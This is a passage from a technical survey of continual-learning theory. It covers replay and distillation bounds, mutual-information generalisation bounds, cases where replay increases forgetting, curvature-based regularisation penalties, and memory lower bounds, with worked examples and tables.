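up to constants and further logarithms. The number $\kappa$ measures how unevenly a wrong predictor's errors are spread over the inputs. For linear functions of Gaussian inputs, $\kappa^2=3$, even if one task's inputs are ten billion times as large as another's. Ignoring the omitted factors, 200 stored samples and ten tasks then allow a model with only 27 parameters. Peng and colleagues name the overparameterised case as a limitation.

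They also allow weights that depend on the data, as in methods that give a task more weight when its loss rises. But the largest weight can be at most $1+1/(Tn_t)$ times the smallest, which is 1.0005 times for ten tasks with 200 samples each. The theorem therefore does not cover a method that doubles the weight of a task it is forgetting.

### Distillation in place of labels

In knowledge distillation, the learner trains the new model to reproduce an earlier model's outputs. The version that Peng and colleagues analyse still stores old inputs, but it replaces their correct labels with these outputs. The new model can imitate either the most recent model on all old inputs or, on each task's inputs, the model saved just after that task. Both options have the same guarantee.

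The proof gives a task $k$ steps in the past a weight of $1/4^k$ per sample. Each model learns from the outputs of imperfect models, so without these shrinking weights the bound would grow exponentially. The noise term also grows in proportion to $T$, because the proof has to cover all $T$ models at once. After ten tasks, the guarantee for the task five steps back is therefore about $10\times4^5$, or 10,000, times looser than the one for replay with true labels.

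Peng and colleagues think this partly explains why methods without true labels forget more, but they say the bound may not be the best possible. Results from language models suggest that much of the weakness comes from the proof. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) penalised changes in a model's predictions on old data, measured by KL divergence, and compared this with ordinary training on the same data. The penalty led to slightly less forgetting, even when the model generated the old data itself and the learner stored no examples.

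### Mutual information between the model and its data

Mutual information offers a way to measure how strongly a trained model depends on its samples without counting parameters. For two random quantities $X$ and $Y$, it is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$I(X;Y)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{XY}\,\|\,P_XP_Y\big).$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is zero if they are independent. If $X$ is a fair coin toss and $Y$ reveals the result, it is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

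*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* studies a learner that pools $b$ stored samples with $n$ current ones and gives every sample equal weight. For losses between 0 and 1 and a fixed buffer size, the bound on the expected generalisation gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(W;\,M,S_T)}{2(b+n)}},$$

where $W$ is the trained model, $M$ the buffer and $S_T$ the current training set. The full version averages this root over random choices of which samples to store. One can derive the bound from the change-of-measure inequality used for PAC-Bayes, by comparing the true pairing of models and datasets with a random pairing.

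Suppose one old task has 200 stored samples and the current task has 5,000. With mutual information held fixed, adding the buffer to the current data raises the denominator from 10,000 to 10,400, which lowers the bound by only 2%. Doubling the buffer lowers it by about another 2%, so the pooled bound depends mainly on the current sample size.

This is misleading as a guide to forgetting, because the old task supplies only 3.8% of the pooled samples. The paper describes the pooled training loss as an unbiased estimate of the average over all tasks, but that holds only if the buffer contains every old sample. For example, suppose a fixed model ignores its data and has a risk of 0.50 on the old task and 0.05 on the new one. Its mutual information with the data is zero, so the formula gives a gap of zero between expected training loss and risk. Yet its expected pooled training loss is 0.067,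 while its average risk over the two tasks is 0.275. The bound is valid if the population risk uses the same weights as the training loss, but it then limits mainly the risk on the current task.

The low weight also affects the optimum that the learner is trained towards. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a model that mixes a component for old data with one for new data. When training uses only new data, the optimal weight for the old component is zero, even if that component is exactly right. Adding old samples to the training data changes this optimum, but adding the old component on the model's side of the loss does not. If both components are correct and 3.8% of the samples are old, the optimal weight for the old component is also 3.8%.

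For the old task alone, the same argument with the buffer in place of the pooled data gives the bound $\sqrt{I(W;M)/2b}$. The table shows how much information the model can contain about each dataset with the bound on the gap held at 0.1.

| Data | Samples | Largest mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Current task and buffer, pooled | 5,200 | 104 nats |
| Current task | 5,000 | 100 nats |
| Buffer | 200 | 4 nats |

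Four nats is less information than six yes-or-no answers can carry. The bound for the old task depends mainly on the buffer size, and it becomes loose once the model contains more than a little information about the individual stored samples.

### Training harder on a small buffer

Extra training lowers the loss on the stored samples but can raise the model's mutual information with them. If the model memorises a random yes-or-no label for each of the 200 samples, the mutual information is at least $200\log2$, or 139 nats. The bound on the gap is then at least 0.59, which is more than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

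A version of the theorem for gradient steps with added Gaussian noise shows how this accumulates. At step $r$, let $\eta_r$ be the learning rate, $\xi_r$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Sigma_r$ the expected covariance of the gradient over random samples. After $R$ steps, for a given buffer, the pooled gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac1{4(b+n)}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\det\Big(I+\frac{\eta_r^2}{\xi_r^2}\Sigma_r\Big)},$$

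where $I$ inside the determinant is the identity matrix. No term in the sum is negative, so further steps can only raise the bound. If every step adds the same amount, four times as many steps double it. More noise, a smaller learning rate or more uniform gradients slow the growth.

Replay speeds up this process for the old samples. If half of each batch comes from the buffer of 200 and half from the 5,000 current samples, the learner uses each stored sample 25 times as often as a current one. Replaying less reduces this repetition, but the training loss on the old samples may then rise, and that loss also enters the bound on the risk.

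The paper also proves that the mutual-information bound is tightest when the buffer contains a single sample, and uses this to argue for small buffers. The proof keeps the relationship between the trained model and the full data fixed and changes only how much of the data enters the bound, so it does not compare learners trained with buffers of different sizes. In the paper's experiments, which did train networks with different buffers, the bounds fell as the total number of samples rose.

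For a deterministic algorithm with continuous parameters, the mutual information can be infinite. A version of the bound that uses losses avoids this. Samples are drawn in pairs, and a coin toss determines which member of each pair the learner trains on. The bound then depends on the mutual information between the coin toss and the difference between the pair's two losses, which is at most $\log2$ per pair.

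This version gives the exact pooled risk if the model makes no training errors and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model errs on 6% of unseen samples. In 6% of pairs, one loss is 1 and the other is 0, so we can tell that the learner trained on the sample with loss 0. In the other pairs both losses are 0, so we can't tell which sample it trained on. The average information is $0.06\log2$, and dividing by $\log2$ gives 0.06. But the calculation requires the losses on unseen samples, which already give a direct estimate of the risk. For an old task, the learner would need to keep extra samples that it never trains on.

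### How replay can increase forgetting

All these guarantees are upper bounds, so they do not show that each added sample reduces forgetting. *Replay can provably increase forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding samples can increase forgetting in overparameterised linear regression, even when the tasks share a minimiser and there is no noise.

A small example with three parameters and ten old tasks shows the mechanism. Each old task contains the input $(1,0,0)$ with the correct output 0, and the last also contains $(1,1,1)$ with the correct output 0. A model that starts at $(0,0,0)$ fits them all. The new task has one input, $(0,0,1)$, with the correct output 1. The parameters $(0,-1,1)$ solve every task.

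Without replay, gradient descent moves to the closest solution of the new task, $(0,0,1)$. The prediction for $(1,1,1)$ is then wrong by 1, so a natural choice is to replay that sample. The closest parameters that fit both this sample and the new task are $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,1)$. They correct the error on $(1,1,1)$ but create an error of $\tfrac12$ on $(1,0,0)$, an input that occurs in every old task.

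| Replayed inputs | Final parameters | Squared error on $(1,0,0)$ | Squared error on $(1,1,1)$ | Average forgetting over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(0,0,1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| $(1,1,1)$ | $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,1)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | $(0,-1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 old tasks of the same kind, average forgetting would be 0.01 without replay and still 0.25 with one replayed sample. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove a general version with inputs of length 1, in which forgetting shrinks as $1/T$ without replay but stays constant with it. Replay increases forgetting here even though it halves the model's squared distance to the shared minimiser, from 1 to 0.5.

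The 2026 recovery theorem assumes that each task has more stored samples than the model has parameters, and that every wrong predictor makes some error on every task. The example violates both assumptions. The buffer holds one sample for three parameters, and the starting model $(0,0,0)$ makes no error on any old task although it is not the true predictor. The 2023 replay bound assumes only a shared minimiser and bounded quantities, so it still applies, but with one stored sample its margin is too large to rule out the increase.

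Replaying a randomly chosen sample can increase forgetting. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues construct two tasks in three dimensions whose solution sets are a line and a plane that meet at about 7 degrees. Without replay, this small angle keeps forgetting low. Replaying a random sample from the first task reduces the plane to a line within it, usually at a larger angle to the original line. This tends to increase forgetting, which is greatest when two lines meet at 45 degrees. They prove that expected forgetting on fresh samples increases by at least 40%, and evaluating their formula exactly gives a factor of about four. In higher dimensions, the increase can persist even when the number of replayed samples is a fixed fraction of the dimension.

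Replay cannot do harm in this setting if there is no forgetting without it, because the stored samples then produce no gradient. For two tasks with a random shared solution, it also does no harm on average if the smallest angle between the solution sets is at least 45 degrees. Above 45 degrees, forgetting decreases as the angle widens.

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues found a similar effect in a small network trained on handwritten digits. When the network learned to tell 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, replaying two samples increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. When it learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay helped at every buffer size they tried. They suggest that the similar shapes of 0 and 6 make the first task more sensitive to the choice of stored samples.

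### Buffer size and model size

Replay can also increase forgetting when the inputs have no special directions but the tasks need different parameters. Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning*, extend the exact formulas for Gaussian inputs to a learner with a buffer. For two tasks with $n$ noiseless samples each, $m$ of them stored from the first, and optima of equal norm, expected forgetting is

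$$\frac np\Big(1+\frac{m}{p-n-m-1}\Big)\|w_2^*-w_1^*\|^2-\frac{n}{p-m}\Big(1-\frac np\Big)\|w_1^*\|^2.$$

The learner starts the second task from its previous parameters, and the formula requires $p\ge n+m+2$. With $m=0$ it reduces to the earlier formula for training without replay. A larger buffer increases the size of both terms. The negative term reflects better knowledge of the first task, and the positive term reflects the added error from fitting examples that follow two different rules.

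The next table uses the same numbers as the earlier example with 200 parameters, 50 samples per task and optima of squared norm 1.

| Stored samples | Forgetting, squared gap 0.4 | Average final risk, squared gap 0.4 | Forgetting, squared gap 1.5 | Average final risk, squared gap 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.088 | 0.650 | 0.188 | 0.891 |
| 25 | −0.094 | 0.649 | 0.236 | 0.960 |
| 50 | −0.099 | 0.651 | 0.314 | 1.064 |

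Replay makes almost no difference to the final risk when tasks are similar, but every stored sample increases it when they are dissimilar. The last row is joint training on all 100 samples, which gives an average risk of 1.064, compared with 1 for the untrained model. The joint solution itself has a risk of only 0.375. Fitting contradictory examples exactly requires large parameter changes, as fitting noisy labels does, and the added risk rises sharply as $n+m$ approaches $p$. If the tasks have the same optimum, the positive term vanishes and a larger buffer always reduces forgetting in this model.

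A larger model reduces both the benefit and the harm of storing samples. With a squared gap of 1.5, storing all 50 samples raises forgetting by 0.002 for 1,000 parameters, compared with 0.13 for 200. This is partly because training barely changes the parameters of such a large model, as in the earlier examples without replay.

Stored samples and model parameters share the same physical memory, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues divided a fixed amount of memory between them in experiments with deep networks. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 56.6% when almost all the memory went to samples, 63.8% when all of it went to the model, and 71.9% when 60% went to samples and 40% to the model. On three other datasets, giving 40% to samples worked best.

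*Head collapse, features stay* distinguishes forgetting in a network's internal features from forgetting in the classifier that turns those features into answers. Very small buffers of stored samples were enough to keep the old classes separable in the features, but keeping the classifier accurate took much larger buffers.

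## How much information about old tasks must be kept

Instead of samples, a learner can keep a summary of its old tasks. The smallest useful summary is the old model itself. When a new task arrives, the learner minimises

$$\hat R_t(w)+\mu\,\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2,$$

where a larger $\mu$ keeps the new parameters closer to the old ones. This penalty treats all directions alike, although the old tasks may be sensitive to movement in some directions and indifferent to others.

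A better summary includes the curvature of the old loss. Moving the weights from a minimum $w_1$ to a nearby $w$ raises the training loss of task 1 by approximately $\frac12(w-w_1)^\top H(w-w_1)$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss at $w_1$. For squared loss the formula is exact, so adding this term to the loss of task 2 has the same effect as training on all the old data too.

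In the earlier example with two parameters, task 1 has input $(1,1)$, task 2 has input $(1,0)$, and the correct output is always 2. After task 1 the parameters are $(1,1)$. The curvature penalty is $\frac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, which is zero along the whole solution line of task 1, so the learner can move to the shared minimiser $(2,0)$. If the learner stores only the diagonal of $H$, the penalty becomes $\frac12(w_1-1)^2+\frac12(w_2-1)^2$. Minimising the sum of this penalty and the task 2 loss, $\frac12(w_1-2)^2$, gives $(1.5,1)$, where the model predicts 2.5 on task 1 and 1.5 on task 2.

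Most practical methods nevertheless use a diagonal matrix. The best known is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) attributes the use of diagonal matrices to limits on memory and computation, and notes that a full matrix can in principle eliminate forgetting.

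### Forgetting and intransigence

A penalty can also stop the model from learning the new task, a failure that researchers call intransigence. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* measures it by the excess risk on each task just after the model has learned it. For two tasks with a shared minimiser,

$$\text{total excess risk}=\underbrace{R_1(w_2)-R_1(w_1)}_{\text{forgetting}}+\underbrace{\big(R_1(w_1)-\min R_1\big)+\big(R_2(w_2)-\min R_2\big)}_{\text{intransigence}}.$$

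The paper computes both parts for linear regression with $n$ samples per task and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The learner fits task 1 without a penalty and may then keep only the fitted parameter vector. The inputs of the two tasks vary along the same axes, so each axis can be treated separately. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average squared inputs of tasks 1 and 2 along one axis.

After task 1, the model's coefficient on this axis has an error of variance $\sigma^2/(na)$, which contributes $\sigma^2/n$ to the risk on task 1. Training on task 2 to convergence without a penalty replaces the coefficient with a new estimate, whose error has variance $\sigma^2/(nb)$. The contribution to the risk on task 1 is now $a\sigma^2/(nb)$, so forgetting is

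$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(\frac ab-1\Big).$$

If $b=0$, the model does not move along the axis and forgets nothing. Forgetting can be large when the new inputs vary only slightly along the axis, because the learner then replaces a good estimate with one that is mostly noise. With $a=1$ and $b=1/n$, forgetting is almost $\sigma^2$ however large $n$ is.

Adding up the axes gives the exact condition for failure. Suppose joint training succeeds, meaning that the number of axes with nonzero inputs is small compared with $n$. The excess risk of plain sequential training then goes to zero if and only if

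$$\sum_{i:\,b_i>0}\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

grows more slowly than $n$. The two tasks have the same true parameters, so neither a joint gap nor a lack of samples for joint training explains the failure.

With a penalty, forgetting along an axis becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{b\,(a-b-2\mu)}{(b+\mu)^2}.$$

Raising $\mu$ reduces forgetting until $\mu=a$. On any axis where task 1 has data, intransigence is also lowest at $\mu=a$, because both quantities depend on the same error in the final coefficient. Reducing forgetting and reducing intransigence conflict when the same $\mu$ must be used for axes with different values of $a$.

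For example, take $n=1{,}000$, $\sigma^2=1$ and two axes. Task 1 measures the first axis well ($a=1$) and task 2 measures it poorly ($b=0.001$). The second axis appears only in task 2 ($a=0$, $b=1$), and its true coefficient is 1.

| Training on task 2 | Forgetting | Intransigence | Total excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.999 | 0.003 | 1.002 |
| $\mu=0.03$ | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
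| $\mu=1$ | 0.000 | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| $\mu=1$ on the first axis, 0 on the second | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| No penalty, but only 100 gradient steps at rate 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Joint training also has a total excess risk of 0.002. A well-chosen uniform penalty removes most of the forgetting, but its total excess risk is still almost twice as high. Stopping early works here because 100 steps are more than enough for the second axis but move the model only 1% of the way along the first.

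In the paper's simulations with 200 parameters, reversing the order of the variances on some axes made the tasks less alike. With the first five reversed, plain training matched the convergence rate of joint training. With the first 15 reversed, plain training failed, but a tuned penalty still matched joint training. With another block of 15 reversed, both sequential methods fell far behind joint training.

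In the paper's example of complete failure, $a=1$ on one axis and $a=1/n^2$ on the other, with $b=1/n$ on both. The first axis needs a large $\mu$ and the second a tiny one, so for noise of variance 1, no uniform $\mu$ brings the total excess risk much below 0.5, whereas joint training achieves $2/n$. The difficulty comes partly from fitting task 1 without a penalty. The paper assumes that the true parameters have length at most 1, but the task 1 estimate on the second axis has an error of variance $n$. A small penalty towards zero on task 1 would prevent that error, and a large uniform $\mu$ on task 2 would then work.

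### The best penalty matrix

With a matrix penalty, the learner can choose a different strength for each axis. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, derive the best choice for any number of linear regression tasks with the same true parameters. Let $\gamma_s$ be the average squared input of task $s$ along one axis, and $n_s$ its sample size. Apart from a small term that depends on the unknown true coefficient, the best strength for task $t$ is

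$$\frac{n_1\gamma_1+\dots+n_{t-1}\gamma_{t-1}}{n_t}.$$

This is the total curvature of the old data divided by the new sample size. The expected squared error $e_t$ of the coefficient then satisfies

$$\frac1{e_t}=\frac1{e_{t-1}}+\frac{n_t\gamma_t}{\sigma^2},$$

as when one combines independent measurements, weighting each by its precision. The error falls with every task that has nonzero inputs along the axis. After the last task it is essentially the error of a model fitted to all the data at once, whatever the order of the tasks. Like the update that Nair and colleagues derived for quadratic losses, this requires storing only the current parameters and one curvature matrix.

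Unpenalised regression cannot accumulate knowledge in this way when each task has fewer samples than parameters, because it fits the noise in the new labels exactly. Zhao and colleagues prove that its squared parameter error stays above the noise variance $\sigma^2$ divided by the largest input variance, even if the old model was perfect. They simulated 20 tasks with 150 samples each and 200 parameters. For this setting, with Gaussian inputs and $\sigma^2=1$, the exact formulas give a final squared error of about 4.1, compared with 0.07 for a model fitted to all 3,000 samples.

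In the simulations, the matrix penalty came close to the pooled model's error. The error of a uniform penalty fell steadily when all tasks had the same input distribution, but stopped falling when each task had 100 times the variance along a few randomly chosen axes. The theory assumes that the inputs of all tasks share the same axes. The random inputs did not share them exactly, but this did little harm. Without the assumption, Zhao and colleagues prove only that some matrix penalty keeps the error from rising.

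They also show that early stopping is equivalent to a matrix penalty. After $m$ steps at learning rate $s$, the equivalent strength on an axis with input variance $\gamma$ is

$$\frac{\gamma(1-s\gamma)^m}{1-(1-s\gamma)^m}.$$

The equivalent penalty is about $1/(sm)$ where the new task's loss is flat and close to zero where the loss is steep. In the two-axis example, 100 steps at rate 0.1 amount to a penalty of 0.1 on the first axis and 0.00003 on the second. Ordinary early stopping thus adapts to the curvature of the new task without storing anything, but it cannot adapt to the curvature of the old tasks, so it matches the best matrix only in favourable cases such as this one.

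### Storing part of the curvature

The learner can save memory by keeping only the most important directions of the old curvature matrix. Li, Wu and Braverman, in *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, count the vectors needed to describe the penalty and relate this number to the excess risk. Their two tasks again have the same true parameters, but the inputs are now random.

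A penalty that uses $k$ vectors can protect at most $k$ independent directions. Suppose the inputs of task 1 have variance $1/(k+1)$ in each of $k+1$ directions, and those of task 2 have variance $1/n$. At least one direction is then unprotected, and noise from task 2 overwrites the coefficient there. By the formula for plain training, this adds about $\sigma^2/(k+1)$ to the risk on task 1, which more data cannot remove if $k$ is fixed.

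Conversely, keeping the curvature in every direction where the old inputs have variance at least $1/n$ is enough to match joint training. The size of this summary depends on how quickly the variances fall. If they halve from one direction to the next, starting at 1, a learner with $n = 2{,}000$ samples needs 11 vectors, whether the model has 200 parameters or a million. If the $i$-th variance is $1/i$, the same learner needs 2,000 vectors, which take as much space as the training inputs.

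Finding the main directions takes a lot of computation for a network, so Li, Wu and Braverman propose compressing the curvature with random sketches. On handwritten digits with permuted pixels or rotated images, a penalty of intermediate size reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it.

In logistic regression, the curvature changes with the parameters, so a curvature matrix computed at the old solution is only approximate at other parameter values. In *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) build a small memory whose curvature matches that of the old data. They start from a 2021 proof that an optimal memory exists for such models, and say that no clear solution has emerged even for networks with one or two layers.

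### How the penalty should change over time

The best matrix penalty grows as old data accumulate, and the same principle applies to uniform penalties. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, study noiseless tasks with a shared minimiser in random order. Let $R$ again limit how much any task's data matrix stretches a vector. Over $k$ rounds, they increase the penalty from about $4.3R^2$ to about $2.2R^2k$, in units where the task loss is half the total squared error. Starting from zero, the expected average loss over all tasks is then at most

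$$\frac{20R^2\|w^*\|^2}{k+1}.$$

For $R=\|w^*\|=1$ and 1,000 rounds, this is 0.020, compared with 0.035 for their best fixed penalty. Levinstein and colleagues asked whether such a rate was possible without any penalty, and the 2026 proofs for unpenalised regression showed that it is in this noiseless setting.

Levinstein and colleagues, however, construct tasks for which every schedule of uniform penalties leaves a loss of order $1/k$ on the tasks already seen, with probability at least one in ten. Using a full curvature matrix instead reduces this loss to zero, but requires storing on the order of $d^2$ numbers rather than $d$.

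Penalties are more useful when labels are noisy. In *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026) prove that the best fixed penalty strength for $T$ tasks grows like $T/\ln T$. Under this scaling, the best penalty for 100 tasks is five times as strong as for 10.

A rough calculation explains the scaling. With a strong penalty $\mu$, each task moves the model about $1/\mu$ of the way to that task's solution. After $T$ tasks, the initial error has shrunk like $e^{-T/\mu}$, up to constants in the exponent, while the remaining noise is proportional to $1/\mu$. If $\mu$ grew in proportion to $T$, the initial error would never vanish. Setting $\mu$ proportional to $T/\ln T$ instead makes the initial error fall as a power of $T$.

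### A lower bound on memory

For some model classes, no summary is much smaller than the old training sets. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, consider yes-no questions, a class of VC dimension $d$, and inputs that take $b$ bits each to write down. One model in the class answers every question in all $k$ tasks correctly. The learner may draw unlimited samples from each task before moving on, and in the end must have an error of at most $\epsilon$ on every task, with probability 99%. For some classes, if $b$ is large enough, it needs memory of order

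$$\frac{kdb}{\epsilon}\ \text{bits}.$$

Learning one task to error $\epsilon$ takes about $d/\epsilon$ samples, which take up $db/\epsilon$ bits. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound therefore equals the memory needed to store a training set for every task. A single model from the class takes about $db$ bits to describe. With 100 tasks and $\epsilon=0.01$, the learner needs memory for about 10,000 models to learn a function that one model could represent.

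The bound also covers improper learners, which may output a function outside the class. It does not cover learners that know the task at test time. Such a learner could store one model per task in about $kdb$ bits, a hundred times less in this example.

### Alice, Bob and Charlie

The proof treats the learner's memory as a message between two people. Suppose Alice has the data for the early tasks and Bob has the data for the last. Alice trains the learner on her tasks and sends its memory to Bob, who continues the training. If they can solve the problem only by exchanging a long message, the learner needs a large memory.

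This argument needs three people. With only two, Alice can send Bob one model that fits her tasks, using about $db$ bits. Bob can then answer from his own data on inputs that occur in his task, and use Alice's model everywhere else. The resulting function makes no errors, but describing it may take far more memory than the learner has. Chen and colleagues therefore add Charlie, who receives a message from Bob and must label one test input without seeing any training data.

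The simplest case uses the numbers from 1 to $B$. Alice has one number, with label 1. Bob has half of all the numbers, chosen at random from the others, all with label 0. Charlie receives either Alice's number or a random one of Bob's, with equal probability, and must give its label.

If Alice sends nothing, Bob cannot tell which of the numbers missing from his set is hers, so he has to describe the set to Charlie, which takes a number of bits proportional to $B$. Suppose Alice instead uses one bit to say whether her number is in the upper or lower half of the range. Bob passes this on, and Charlie answers 1 for any number in that half, which is right about 75% of the time. To reach a success rate of two thirds, either Alice must send some constant amount of information or Bob must send on the order of $B$ bits.

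The next step combines many copies of this game. Alice fills each cell of a table with $k$ rows and $d$ columns with a random number from 1 to $B=kd$. Each row is a task. Its inputs each consist of the row, a column and the number in that cell, and all have label 1. Bob's task covers one random row. For each column of that row, he has inputs with half of the possible numbers, never including Alice's, and all have label 0. Charlie has to label an input from that row.

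Because Alice does not know which row Bob has, a message from her much shorter than $kd$ bits contains, on average, almost no information about any one cell. Bob must then send of order $B$ bits, where $B = kd$. The learner therefore needs memory of order $kd$ whether Alice's message is long or short.

A model that fits all the tasks only has to specify Bob's row and the $d$ numbers in it. With 100 rows and 10 columns, that takes about 107 bits, whereas the lower bound on memory is proportional to the number of entries, 1,000. The learner needs the extra memory because it does not know which row will matter until the last task arrives. The Ideal Continual Learner keeps every remaining solution for the same reason.

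To get the full bound, Chen and colleagues use about $k/\epsilon$ rows and make each cell require about $b$ bits. They replace the numbers with lines in a finite grid, because Charlie needs much more information about a line to recognise a point. Larger numbers alone would not be enough, since Alice could still use a short message to narrow a number of any size down to one of 100 random groups.

### Several passes over the tasks

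Going through the sequence more than once can greatly reduce the memory. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that makes $c$ passes and, apart from logarithmic factors and powers of $c$, needs

$$\Big(\frac k\epsilon\Big)^{2/c}db\ \text{bits}.$$

For $k=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, $k/\epsilon$ is 10,000, and using four passes reduces the memory from $10{,}000\,db$ to $100\,db$. That is about the memory needed to store one model per task, but the learner no longer needs to know the task at test time. The table also shows how many samples the algorithm draws when $d=10$, ignoring the same factors.

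| Passes | Memory | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, storing a training set per task | $10{,}000\,db$ | 100,000 |
| 4 | $100\,db$ | 110 million |
| 8 | $10\,db$ | 1.1 million |
| 37 | about $2\,db$ | 30,000 |

The hidden factors could offset much of the saving at these sizes. With few passes, the algorithm also needs many samples to keep its memory small.

The algorithm is a form of boosting. It trains a series of rough classifiers, each on a small sample weighted towards examples the earlier ones got wrong, and combines them by majority vote. Ordinary boosting stores a weight for every training example, which would take too much memory. Here the learner draws fresh examples on each pass, runs the stored classifiers on them to compute their weights, and keeps each example with a probability that depends on its weight. It ignores the examples with the highest weights, which adds a little error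 but avoids drawing a huge number of examples.

A majority vote is usually not a member of the original class. A proper learner, which must output a member, still needs memory of order $kdb/(c^3\epsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors. Its number of passes therefore has to grow as a power of $k/\epsilon$, whereas a learner that outputs a majority vote needs a number proportional to $\log(k/\epsilon)$. Chen and colleagues see their algorithm as support for replay, and suggest that robots and self-driving cars often revisit similar environments.

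### Perfect memory and NP-hardness

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, study what a learner must do to never forget. For each task, a criterion such as a maximum training loss defines a set of acceptable parameters. An optimal learner's parameters must always be acceptable for every task so far, which means they lie in the intersection of those tasks' sets.

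Two parameter vectors are equivalent if no possible task accepts one and rejects the other. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one vector from every group of equivalent vectors that all tasks so far accept. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that an optimal learner needs perfect memory if the possible tasks are varied enough. For example, if each group has a possible task that accepts only that group, a learner that cannot reconstruct any vector from one of the groups accepted so far would fail if that group's task came next.

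The definition of an optimal learner requires success on every sequence of possible tasks. No learner can meet this requirement, because two tasks that accept different groups have no common solution. The argument works if it is restricted to sequences with a common solution, but it gives a much weaker lower bound on memory than the three-party argument. According to Chen and colleagues, it implies only about $db$ bits for proper learners, which is the size of one model.

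In their second result, Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the acceptable sets include every polytope, a shape with flat sides. A fast algorithm for it would therefore also solve many problems thought to have no fast algorithm. They reach the same conclusion for tropical hypersurfaces, which are also made of flat pieces.

The paper's example is linear regression with a maximum error on each training sample. Each sample limits the parameters to the region between two parallel planes, and the intersection of these regions is a polytope. If the learner has stored all the samples, it can find a common solution in polynomial time by linear programming. The example therefore does not show that continual linear regression is hard for a learner with stored data. Any hardness must come from how the learner represents the solution sets of old tasks or from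 more complicated models.

Knoblauch and colleagues use the need for perfect memory to explain why replay often outperforms penalties in benchmarks. Their explanation fits penalties that store too little about the old solutions, but for linear regression with squared loss, a penalty with the full curvature matrix is a perfect memory.

### Why random linear tasks need so little memory

These worst cases seem to contradict the results on unpenalised linear regression, where a learner that keeps only its current parameters forgets little if the tasks come in random order. Much of the difference comes from whether the learner must do well on every task or only on average.

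In the table game, suppose the learner remembers only the number of Bob's row, and answers 0 for every input in that row and 1 for everything else. It is always wrong on one of Alice's tasks but makes no errors on her other tasks or on Bob's. With 100 rows, it needs only seven bits of memory, and its average error over all 101 tasks is about 1%. A learner can fail in the same way and still have an average loss of order $1/k$, as in the bounds for random linear tasks. Chen and colleagues rule out this failure by requiring a small error on every task.

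Knowing the task at test time would also make this game trivial, because all of Alice's labels are 1 and all of Bob's are 0. The memory is needed to tell which task an input came from.

In linear regression, unlike in the table game, each task's solutions form a flat set. As Peng and colleagues point out, one solution and a $d\times d$ matrix therefore describe all the common solutions, regardless of the number of tasks. In the earlier worst case, where the solution lines turned gradually, a learner that had also stored the three distinct entries of a $2\times2$ curvature matrix would have found the shared minimiser after the second task and stayed there.

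Random order helps even without this matrix, because the next task comes from the same distribution as the old ones. If tasks are drawn repeatedly from a fixed collection, the learner also sees many of them again, much as it would in several passes. In the table game, by contrast, the last task differs from all the earlier ones and depends on a detail of just one of them.

The guarantees for random order also assume noiseless labels. With noisy labels, plain training can fail after only two tasks, even if they share a minimiser, as the condition on $\sum a_i/b_i$ shows. In that case, using a curvature matrix would reduce the risk to that of joint training.

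## When sequential learning is no worse than learning from scratch

When task $t$ arrives, a sequential learner continues from its old model and reaches $w_t$, while a learner that starts from scratch on the same samples reaches $v_t$. Sequential learning is no worse on the new task if $R_t(w_t)\le R_t(v_t)$, which means that forward transfer is not negative. Conditions on forgetting, such as the covariance condition for Gibbs posteriors, instead concern the effect of later tasks on an old one.

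Whether sequential learning does worse than learning from scratch can depend on how long each learner trains. If both train to convergence and the training loss has a single minimiser, they end at the same model, so the old tasks make no difference. The starting point affects the result if the loss has many minimisers, as in an overparameterised model, or if training stops early. With early stopping, the comparison is fair only if both learners take the same number of steps.

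### Linear regression

In the Gaussian regression model of Lin and colleagues, with $p$ parameters and $n<p$ samples per task, gradient descent starts from zero and fits each training set exactly. By the distance recursion, fitting task 2 multiplies the expected squared distance to its optimum $w_2^*$ by $r=1-n/p$ and adds a noise term that does not depend on the starting point. Learning task 1 first is therefore no worse exactly when it brings the model at least as close to $w_2^*$ as the all-zero model is:

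$$\mathbb E\|w_1-w_2^*\|^2\le\|w_2^*\|^2.$$

Applying the recursion to task 1 gives the left side:

$$\mathbb E\|w_1-w_2^*\|^2=r\|w_2^*\|^2+(1-r)\|w_1^*-w_2^*\|^2+\frac{n\sigma^2}{p-n-1}.$$

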